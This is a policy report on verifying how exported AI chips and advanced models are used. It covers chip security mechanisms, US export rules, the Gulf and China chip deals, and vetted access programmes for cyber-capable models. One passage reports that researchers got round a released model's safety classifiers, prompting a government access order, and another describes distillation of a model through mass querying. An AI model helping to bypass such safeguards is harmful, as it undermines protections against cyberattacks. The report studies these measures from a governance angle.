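To stop a developer from submitting one model for testing and releasing another, the developer and inspectors can use a trusted execution environment. This is a sealed part of a processor that runs only code both sides have approved and hides each side's secrets from the other. During the test, it can record a digital fingerprint that changes if the model's code or weights change. If the developer runs the released model in the same kind of environment, inspectors can compare its fingerprint with the one from the test.

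Nvidia's chips already have a feature of this kind, called Confidential Computing. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of the check to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Even a harmless update changes the fingerprint, so the developer must declare the change or repeat the tests.

Matching fingerprints prove that the results belong to the model that inspectors examined, but not that the tests would have revealed every danger or that the developer isn't running a different model elsewhere. Finding such a model would again require a full account of the recipient's chips.

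### Six layers of verification

Because any one check can fail, Baker and colleagues propose six that work largely independently. Together they would test four claims:

- The recipient's models and their outputs came from the work it declared.
- Those models have the properties it reported, such as their test results.
- Its known data centres have no unexplained computing time.
- It has no hidden data centres or large hidden collections of chips.

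| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | The chip keeps protected records of its activity | Some versions are common, but secure ones need development |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs development |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate total computing, and trusted chips re-run part of the declared work | Needs development |
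| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report breaches through a protected channel | Ready |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Usable with little preparation |
| National intelligence | States gather evidence from human and electronic sources | In use for other purposes |

If three layers each had a 40% chance of catching a breach and failed independently, together they would catch it 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). In practice, some would fail for the same reason. For example, a small, loyal team could defeat both a whistleblower programme and interviews by keeping quiet and lying convincingly.

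Types of evidence also differ in who can use them. A supplying government may be willing to act on its own intelligence, but Baker and colleagues point out that other parties find such evidence hard to verify. A shared body would struggle to justify a penalty with it, especially if the government refused to reveal its source. Whistleblowers and interviews could inform a shared body directly.

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but they expect recipients to be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The proposal also covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it could miss the 200 chips in the example above. A supplier making an offer today would have to rely mainly on inspectors, employees and intelligence.

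### Chips built to prove how they are used

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would build several of these checks into the equipment. A secure processor sits next to the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. It can save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips the AI chip can connect to. If someone tries to open the case, the device disables the chip. A recipient could use the device to prove, without showing anyone its code, that a chip was not used in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

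The secure processor raises a privacy objection because it handles the models and data that the recipient most wants to protect. Their confidentiality depends on the device having no back door (a hidden way in). Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on flexHEGs, take this risk seriously and mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest using open designs that outside experts can examine, or developing a new design jointly so that each country has to justify its choices to the others.

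If rivals can't work together, two blocs could each make a processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A back door in one processor would then be useless by itself, and other countries could trust the device as long as the two blocs weren't colluding. Duplication costs more, but Aarne and Petrie think a rise in overhead from 5% to 10%, for example, wouldn't necessarily make the idea unworkable.

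Someone could also tamper with the devices during production. Aarne and Petrie propose testing about one in every 1,000 finished devices in detail. If an attacker compromised 1,000 of them, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. The chance is almost the same for 50 chips in the inspection example, because both samples contain one bad item on average.

The sovereignty objection concerns who can switch the chips off. If the supplier can, delivered chips become more like a hosted model. In the earlier example, delivering a quarter of the chips each year required a 26% chance of detection and punishment. A switch controlled by the supplier would reduce this to 17%. But the recipient might reject the offer for fear that the supplier would use the switch to enforce new demands. Aarne and Petrie themselves warn that one bloc could exploit deliberate flaws in a licensing mechanism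 to restrict another's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The supplier could also use devices that only report, which would give it less leverage but might make the offer easier to accept.

### The US Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring much simpler checks. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Negotiators have since added it to the annual defence bill, whose final text came out on 8 December 2026. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported the next day that Congress was on track to pass the measure within days.

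Huizenga set out a detailed version in June 2026, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI data-centre chips, meaning a reliable way to check whether someone has illegally diverted them. The department could choose among several methods:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
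- regular statements from a US-headquartered operator, or another company the department trusts, that every chip is accounted for
- location signals between the chip and a trusted server
- any other method that provides significant confidence

Requirements could differ by region and by company. The amendment does not direct the department to require kill switches, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. This weakens the sovereignty objection but leaves the problem of stolen keys for later. The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. It would also have to propose how the rules could work in countries with strict laws on data privacy or keeping data within their borders.

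Industry accounts differ on whether location tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, recalls Nvidia representatives saying in private that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

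In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, identifies an important gap that the June amendment retains from the committee's version. The audits have to be "periodic", but they need not be random or unannounced. An operator that knows the date can bring in chips from elsewhere, and a sample of 200 would then no longer give a 98% chance of detection. Rehman also objects that the department would have a year to introduce the first checks, up from 180 days in the original bill.

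The checks would mainly inform the US government. Under the June amendment, the Commerce Department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, but it would not have to keep one or give it to the host country, a shared body or the public. The committee's version required companies to tell BIS when a check failed to rule out diversion, but the amendment only lets the department require this. Rehman wants the record to be mandatory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty. For that, other countries would also need a way to confirm that the record was accurate.

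BIS may do little of the checking. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would require ten more full-time BIS staff and cost $12 million between 2026 and 2031. The staff and money would go towards writing rules, processing licences, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing reports, leaving little for visits to data centres.

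### Easier export terms for chips with security features

Some supporters see location checks as a way to sell more chips as well as to stop smuggling. According to a draft bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, better detection could lead to more flexible controls and "streamlined and larger shipments" for more partners. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that if a supplier could verify how exported chips were used, it might be able to replace bans on whole countries with narrower rules that serve the same security aims and let American companies earn more.

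Easier terms could also strengthen compliance. Suppose that, in the earlier example, easier terms add 1 a year to the value of access, while the checks add 0.5 to the burden of the commitments. With an outside option of 6.5, the recipient's yearly loss from a cut-off doubles from 0.5 to 1. The chance of detection and punishment needed for compliance falls from 67% to 39%, and the checks should also make detection more likely.

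The benefits a supplier offers should depend on what the security feature can prove. Location checks could justify larger shipments to a country where smuggling is the main concern. But they reveal nothing about remote users, so the supplier would need evidence about customers or their computing work before relaxing limits on remote use.

For now, recipients have no guarantee of a reward. The June amendment calls for the Commerce Department to include any recommendations for more flexible export rules in a report due within 210 days, but it does not require the department to adopt them. The Congressional Budget Office expected the committee's version to increase the number of licences that BIS refuses. Under the amendment, the department could waive the checks if they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and it had no other way to deal with a sufficient supply of foreign chips without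 such requirements.

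## Attaching conditions to chip sales

Between January 2025 and January 2026, the US government designed three sets of conditions for selling AI chips abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule set terms for almost every country at once. In the Gulf, the Commerce Department approved sales to two named companies on terms it has not published. A third set of terms reopened sales of older chips to China. Under all three, anything the recipient disclosed would go to BIS.

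| | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Gulf approvals, November 2025 | H200 rule, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | About 50,000 H100s for each middle-group country, and more for trusted companies | Up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain | Case-by-case licences for older chips to China |
| Disclosure | Reports from approved data-centre companies | "Reporting requirements", with no public text | US sales data, customer checks, lists of remote users |
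| Who checks | BIS, with visits to sites | BIS | A US laboratory for the chips, BIS for the rest |
| Outcome | BIS never enforced it | G42 gained licence-free access in July 2026 | Few deliveries, and Nvidia had stopped shipping by November 2026 |

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips almost without limit. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect a refusal. More than 100 countries fell in between, each with a limit of about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 H100s did not count towards the limit, which spared universities and small firms most of the process.

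To double its country's limit, a middle-group government had to bring its export controls, technology security and clean-energy policy closer to those of the United States. The extra 50,000 chips were therefore a reward more for aligning with American policy than for providing information.

Companies could get access to far more chips through validated end user status than governments could by signing agreements. BIS created this programme in 2007 for trusted civilian buyers in China and opened it to data centres in October 2024. Applicants had to describe their security, suppliers and customers, and accept visits by US officials. The Diffusion Rule then split the status in two. A company from the United States or an allied country could apply once for approval worldwide, provided it kept at least 75% of its AI compute in those countries and no more than 7% in any other single country. A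 company from the middle group had to apply for each country separately, but could buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 H100s over two years, more than six times the basic limit for a whole country.

The status is worth less to a company if BIS might withdraw it. In August 2025 the agency announced that it would end the validated status under which Samsung and SK Hynix had equipped their chip factories in China. BIS described this as closing a loophole and did not accuse either company of breaking its commitments. It later gave them annual licences instead. Those approvals covered chipmaking tools, but a data-centre company deciding whether to open its records to BIS would also conclude that its status might not last, even if it kept its commitments.

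The Biden administration gave two main reasons for such a broad rule. It argued that controls aimed at China had moved smuggling and Chinese-run computing into third countries, and that a worldwide limit would leave fewer places for them to go. It also wanted developers to train the most capable models in the United States and allied countries, under security standards that it could set. As a form of conditional access, the rule had another advantage: BIS published the terms in advance, so a company in Brazil could learn, before speaking to anyone in Washington, how many chips it might get and what it would have to report.

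Partners objected to their ranking. The rule put ten members of the European Union in the allied group and the other seventeen in the middle one, along with Israel, India, Singapore and Switzerland. The European Commission replied that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) lists Nvidia among the companies that opposed the rule from its announcement. Nvidia argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness without improving security.

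The design was also weak because a country's basic limit did not depend on how open the country was. A government that published a full register of its data centres would have had the same limit of 50,000 chips as one that published nothing.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying that it burdened companies and offended dozens of countries. As a result, nobody knows whether the reporting duties would have worked.

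For the next eighteen months the rule remained in the federal code, but BIS did not enforce it. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, whether the agency could suspend a rule through a press release. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO decided that the promise to repeal the rule was not yet a final action, but that the instruction not to enforce it was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. BIS gave no sign that it would submit the instruction.

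The formal repeal came on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips. Morrison Foerster note that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made chips and one licence exception for manufacturing. BIS removed the control on model weights. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the new rule. A government negotiating with BIS over chips may reasonably question whether BIS can make commitments on behalf of the United States.

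### The replacement that BIS withdrew

The Commerce Department promised a replacement when it abandoned the Diffusion Rule. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, predicted that new restrictions might give Washington leverage in trade negotiations. In line with that prediction, a draft that became public in March 2026 tied very large chip purchases to talks between governments.

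BIS did not issue the draft. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), the agency sent a rule to the White House for review on 26 February and withdrew it on 13 March. The government's regulatory agenda had described that rule as a repeal of parts of the Diffusion Rule and a "more streamlined framework" for exports, so it is probably the same document as the draft, though BIS has not explained the withdrawal.

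Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that the Diffusion Rule was not "worth replacing", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). He said the rule would have held back AI around the world, but promised further action on chips. The November rule set no general terms for large purchases.

Talks between governments still matter for these purchases, as the Gulf deals show, but the chance of a common procedure disappeared with the draft. A country that wants 100,000 chips cannot look up what it would have to disclose or be confident that its neighbour will face the same demands.

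### The approvals for G42 and Humain

G42 started making concessions well before it received its own large allocation of chips. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 the following April and took a seat on its board. The two companies also signed their assurance agreement, whose text remains private. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises.

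A financial penalty is useful because Microsoft can apply it to a minor breach without ending the relationship. But Microsoft owns part of G42 and sells services through it. A public dispute would reduce the value of that investment, so Microsoft has some reason to settle problems quietly.

The two governments became more directly involved in May 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a US-UAE technology framework and a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, the largest such site outside the United States (*UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that a preliminary agreement in 2025 would let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips.

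In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi company. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which were among Nvidia's most advanced chips at the time. A GB300 has more than twice the computing power of an H100, so each company's limit was equivalent to at least 70,000 H100s. The Diffusion Rule would have set a basic limit of 50,000 H100s for the whole of the UAE.

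The U.S. Department of Commerce has published very little about what it asked for in return for approving the chip exports. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* refers to "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but doesn't list them. It says that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) "is engaging with the companies" about the requirements and will monitor compliance. This wording leaves unclear whether the parties had settled the terms when the department announced the approvals.

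G42 calls its compliance system the Regulated Technology Environment. In its press release, G42 (2025) describes the system as a framework that it pioneered and that won approval under Commerce and BIS guidelines. The release does not set out the framework's rules, name an auditor, or explain what G42 reports and how often. Other governments in the region might want to know who rents computing power on the campus, but they cannot find out from the release.

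### Licence-free access for the UAE

Less than eight months later, the United States largely stopped requiring licences when a rule of 10 July 2026 moved the UAE into a group of favoured countries. Freifeld notes that the UAE is the only member of that group outside the multilateral export control regimes, through which supplier countries coordinate their controls and exchange information. The UAE was thus treated as a close ally without joining the bodies that would have made its exports more visible to other governments.

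The rule approves particular recipients, as the validated end user programme did. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) lists Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, along with G42 and its subsidiary Core42. State-owned corporations and government contractors do not qualify merely because of their connection with the state. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several other American companies can also receive chips in the UAE without a licence. The department promised to look favourably on applications for MGX, an Emirati investment company.

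When BIS drops a licence requirement, the conditions on past shipments lapse. The new rule could therefore release G42 from reporting duties it accepted in November 2025, unless BIS attached equivalent duties to the new approval. The rule also removes the licence review. Officials had argued over licences for G42 because the company might serve Chinese customers, and a former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new system leaves no room for that debate inside the administration.

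Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* reports that the approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. This expiry date gives BIS more leverage than a power to revoke would, because access ends if BIS does nothing. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports that G42 has to become American within nine months, almost exactly as long as the approval lasts. If the two deadlines are linked, the United States is offering chips first and withholding permanent status until G42 changes its corporate nationality.

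Changing nationality would bring G42 more fully under American law. BIS might learn a good deal about who owns the company, but critics are more worried about its customers. Mattone reports that they fear Chinese users could end up renting the computing power.

The recorded benefits to the United States are mostly diplomatic and financial. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited the UAE's defence partnership with Washington and its commitments to protect sensitive US technology. BIS added that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Freifeld also mentions Emirati help against Iran. These may be good reasons to sell chips, but they make it hard to tell what the security and reporting conditions contributed. In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*,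 Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) find it unclear what the United States got in return for relaxing its controls.

Senator Warren objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency company, and pointed to reported concerns about chips being diverted to China. Whether or not the charge is true, a supplier's threat to cut off access is less believable when people suspect that the supplier has a private interest in the recipient's success.

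Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that G42's data-centre company has finished two buildings and is starting to commission them. They will provide the first 200 megawatts, or 4%, of the campus's planned 5 gigawatts. At roughly 2 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server, 200 megawatts could run about 100,000 GB300s, nearly three times the number that G42 could buy under the November 2025 approval. However, some of that capacity will serve American companies such as OpenAI, and the chips may not have arrived yet.

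Humain started from the same number of chips as G42 on the same day, but Saudi Arabia has not joined the favoured group, and Humain still has to buy under licence. Nothing in the public record suggests that Humain reported less than G42 or broke a commitment, so US relations with each government better explain the difference.

### What the H200 rule asks for

The rule for China took effect on 15 January 2026. BIS limited it to chips with less than 21,000 TPP and less than 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, which covers Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X but excludes the newer Blackwell generation. The chips also had to be already on sale in the United States. Exports to Chinese companies' data centres outside China and Macau still faced the presumption of denial, so the rule encouraged those companies to use the chips at home.

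Several certifications deal with American supply. The exporter has to show that the sale will not delay any US customer's order for advanced chips or shift manufacturing capacity away from chips for American users. BIS also caps exports of a chip to China at half of what the exporter has shipped to US customers since the product's launch. To send 600,000 H200s to China, Nvidia would need to have sold at least 1.2 million in the United States. As American buyers move to newer chips, that US total will grow more slowly and the limit will become close to fixed.

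These clauses give BIS detailed sales figures from the exporter. They don't cover the buyer, so a Chinese company mainly faces delay and uncertainty.

The independent laboratory, which must have no financial interest in the deal, chooses a sample from each shipment and tests it in the United States. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time and for any reason. If it does, every exporter using that laboratory loses access to case-by-case review until the exporter finds another.

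Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, the testing requirement brings the chips through the United States on their way to China. Entering the United States makes them subject to the 25% tariff, which Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes as part of the arrangement. The testing requirement looks like a verification measure, but it also helps to raise revenue.

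Information about the recipient comes from the certifications about customers. The list of remote users covers only those who are located in the eight places that BIS names, or whose owners are. The list is a forecast made for the licence application, and the certification contains no duty to update it. BIS would have to write that duty into each licence, and it does not publish the licences.

In one certification, a buyer that rents out computing power must promise not to transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to any end user not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this could stop a Chinese cloud company from releasing an open-weight model that it had trained on H200s, since anyone could download it. This may be the most burdensome promise in the rule for a company like Alibaba, which rents out computing power and has built much of its reputation on open-weight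 models. BIS does not discuss open release, and a narrower reading is possible.

BIS seems to have expected little extra work. It estimated that the change would bring 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes for each application. This estimate covers filling in the form and probably leaves out most of the work of compiling customer lists. Those lists are also hard to check, because US officials cannot visit a data centre in China without Beijing's cooperation. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals, according to three people with knowledge of the matter. Staff under such pressure are less likely to question an applicant's customer list.

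Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status. Legislators could use the list to question BIS, but other governments and the public could not.

### Approved buyers and few deliveries

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy H200s, but none had received any. In mid-July, Kessler said that shipments had begun but were "very few". By then a unit of the telecoms manufacturer ZTE and two other companies had also won approval to buy advanced American chips.

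China had meanwhile introduced its own import licenses. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) reported in August that the first chips were reaching ByteDance and Tencent. James understood the US licenses to cover up to 100,000 chips per company. Most of each company's chips had to stay outside the mainland.

The chips then began to accumulate in Hong Kong, where about 600,000 were in storage by early November, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Hong Kong is a convenient place to store the chips because US export rules treat it as part of China, while Beijing can still keep them off the mainland.

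The stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would be $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Sales in earlier quarters cannot make up the difference if exports were still minimal in July. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips as sold, or the figure of 600,000 is too high.

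On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The January rule still allows exporters to apply.

Beijing's reluctance to rely on American technology reportedly explains the missing deliveries. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited quantities of chips for training models, with total approvals possibly below 200,000. The officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for running finished models. This division is plausible because, as AsiaOne notes, Chinese alternatives have yet to match the H200, particularly for training with Nvidia's software.

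The evidence for this explanation is good for the autumn, when American approvals were in place and the chips had reached Hong Kong, but the companies still could not get most of them. The evidence is weaker for the decision to stop shipping. Nvidia may have seen no point in adding to the stockpile, or it may have expected Washington to take a harder line.

### Price, trust and substitutes

Chinese buyers turned the chips down for reasons other than price. At the end of October, a seller in mainland China offered a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. Companies willing to pay that much would presumably have accepted a 25% tariff and a customer list.

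Chinese companies had only partial control over whether to accept the offer. For them, access was probably worth the cost and better than the alternatives. The Chinese government also considered the risk of dependence and the sales that Chinese chipmakers would lose, and it reached a different conclusion. A supplier that judges the value of its offer by the buyers' eagerness can therefore be badly wrong when the buyers' government can block imports. This was much less of a problem in the UAE, where the state and its leading AI company wanted the same chips.

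China also had less reason than the UAE to trust Washington, since it could expect more disputes later and had seen the United States ban the H200 and then allow it within a few years. The outcome fits Drezner's prediction about allies and adversaries, but the UAE's known concessions concern investment and ownership, and outsiders cannot measure how much it disclosed.

The United States itself supplied some of the substitutes. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that complies with the export limits. The order is worth over $35 billion at list prices, or roughly $12,000 a card. If the cards need no licence, their buyers can get a lot of American computing power without filing a list of users or promising anything about model weights. Smuggled and indirectly shipped chips gave them another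 way round the conditions. Growing Chinese production adds to these options, and Beijing has reason to protect it.

The reported reasons for Beijing's restrictions concern dependence, which an unconditional sale would also have created, so the China case does not prove that transparency conditions drive recipients away. Beijing may also dislike the user lists, but this case offers no way to separate the two motives. The Gulf case does not prove that access secures oversight either. G42 accepted conditions that the public cannot read, and within eight months the United States had removed the licence they were attached to.

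The two offers also differed in size and quality. G42 could buy the latest generation of chips, soon in unlimited numbers, while the Chinese companies could buy an older chip, the H200. The Chinese quantities were still large by the standards of the Diffusion Rule. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so a licence for 100,000 H200s gave one Chinese company twice the rule's basic limit for a country such as Portugal.

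### Information about model safety

As far as the public record shows, none of the three designs involved asking recipients how dangerous their models were. The Diffusion Rule came closest. Its drafters worried that advanced models could help people build weapons or attack computer systems, and they required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This controlled where the weights went, but a company could comply fully without testing a model or reporting a result.

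The Commerce Department mentions security and reporting in its statements about the Gulf. Either could in principle include safety tests, but there is no published evidence that it does. The H200 rule restricts the transfer of model weights but does not address the model's abilities.

The omission matters even for the small deliveries made so far. An H200 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the kind of arithmetic common in training. If 10,000 of them ran for 90 days at 40% of that speed, they would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and requires developers who offer one in the EU to evaluate it and report serious incidents. Each of the Chinese companies that received about 10,000 chips could therefore train a model above the European threshold in three months.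 BIS would learn from the American licence who was expected to rent the chips, but not what the model could do.

A supplier could add such a question without building a new system, because the H200 rule already requires the exporter to collect information from the data centre's operator before shipment. A further certification could require the operator to report any training run above a stated size and to have an independent body test the resulting model before release. The results could go to a shared body as well as to BIS, which might make the request easier for a Chinese company to accept. The requirement would make the offer less attractive to Beijing if officials there saw it as another form of American supervision. The H200 episode suggests that the supplier should find out how Beijing sees it before the chips leave the factory.

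## Attaching conditions to the use of advanced models

A developer that hosts its own model can attach conditions that a chip seller can't enforce, because it can see its customers' requests, refuse them, and close an account within minutes. The customer then keeps only the answers it has already received, whereas a chip buyer can go on using its chips for years.

Harvard Law Review describes distillation, in which users send a model a huge number of questions and train their own model on the replies. A customer that did this for months before losing access would keep part of the model's ability. Suppliers therefore have reason to monitor how customers use a model as well as check who they are.

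### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of security teams

Both companies set special conditions for models that are good at finding software flaws, because that ability helps attackers as well as defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, and the company did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and promised a public report within 90 days. Partners were to share information with one another as far as they could.

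The first terms kept much of this information inside the programme. In May, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun letting partners reveal that they were taking part and share their findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public. The earlier secrecy was defensible because publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. But a regulator outside the programme could have overseen a bank or power company without knowing what that company's suppliers had found.

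By June, partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic was admitting about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. If so, applicants could soon turn to those developers instead, and Anthropic would have less power to set conditions.

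In October 2026 Anthropic absorbed Glasswing into a wider scheme with three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out what each level requires.

| Level | Who can apply | What they must provide | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID or business registration, and a description of their security work | Anthropic, usually within two days |
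| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | The same, plus evidence of their record in authorised attack testing | Anthropic, with a target of two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | The same, plus proof that they may test critical systems and a list of tasks the lower level blocks | Anthropic together with the US government |

An in-house team applying for Red Team Access also has to name its leader, give its approximate size, and supply evidence such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public registry, but for security controls, such as background checks on staff, it relies on the applicant's own statement. It also keeps customers' data, by default for 30 days for Mythos models, so it can compare customers' stated plans with their actual use. A BIS officer reading a list of a data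 centre's intended remote users has no record of use to compare it with.

Anthropic can apply small penalties as well as large ones. If an organisation using its developer console exceeds its permitted number of users, all its workspaces lose the special access until the number comes down. Customers have good reason to expect this penalty because it is automatic and reversible, and Anthropic loses little by imposing it. For activity that violates its policies, the company can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

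OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak, with two access levels, Blue and Red. OpenAI may ask an organisation for information to verify its identity, and about its security capabilities, the defensive work it wants to do and the workspace it will use. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI had already put know-your-customer and identity checks on GPT-5.4 Cyber, a specialised model it released in April 2026.

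In both programmes, applicants first send their information to a company that also writes the rules and sells the product. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. Anthropic's reasons for caution include a risk that the customer's government could compel access, and a customer's focus on serving military, intelligence or law enforcement agencies. A foreign water company could therefore be refused because of the laws it operates under, however much it disclosed about itself.

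### Limits based on ownership

Anthropic bars companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran from buying its services, but some got access through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, it extended the ban to businesses controlled from those countries (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). The threshold is more than 50% ownership, direct or indirect, according to RTÉ. A joint venture split equally between a Chinese and a Singaporean company would therefore fall just below it.

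Anthropic's restriction on its models is a ban, because no promise by the customer can lift it. Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies under their control to share data or help intelligence services, wherever those companies operate. If so, even a sincere promise gives little assurance. The US government takes a different view on chips. An exporter could get a licence to sell H200 chips to Alibaba by filing customer checks and a list of remote users, but disclosing the same information would not get Alibaba access to Anthropic's models.

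### The order of 12 June 2026

Governments can impose conditions on a model after its developer has released it. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 came with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests likely to help with cyberattacks.

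The US government, the UK AI Security Institute (Britain's state body for testing AI models) and several private groups spent thousands of hours in total helping to test Fable's safeguards before its release. According to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to Anthropic said the government had approved the launch.

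Amazon researchers then found a way round Fable's safeguards, and their report reached the government. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

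Because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, everyone lost access, which then came back in stages.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | More than 100 approved US institutions |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | A set of approved US organisations |

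The shutdown shows that speed and precision can conflict when a supplier suspends access. A supplier that doesn't know who its customers are must cut off all of them or none. The identity checks in Anthropic's October programme would make a narrower suspension possible, though only for the customers enrolled in it. Verifying a company also doesn't reveal each employee's nationality.

### Whether using a model is an export

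Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A BIS regulation lets the agency tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

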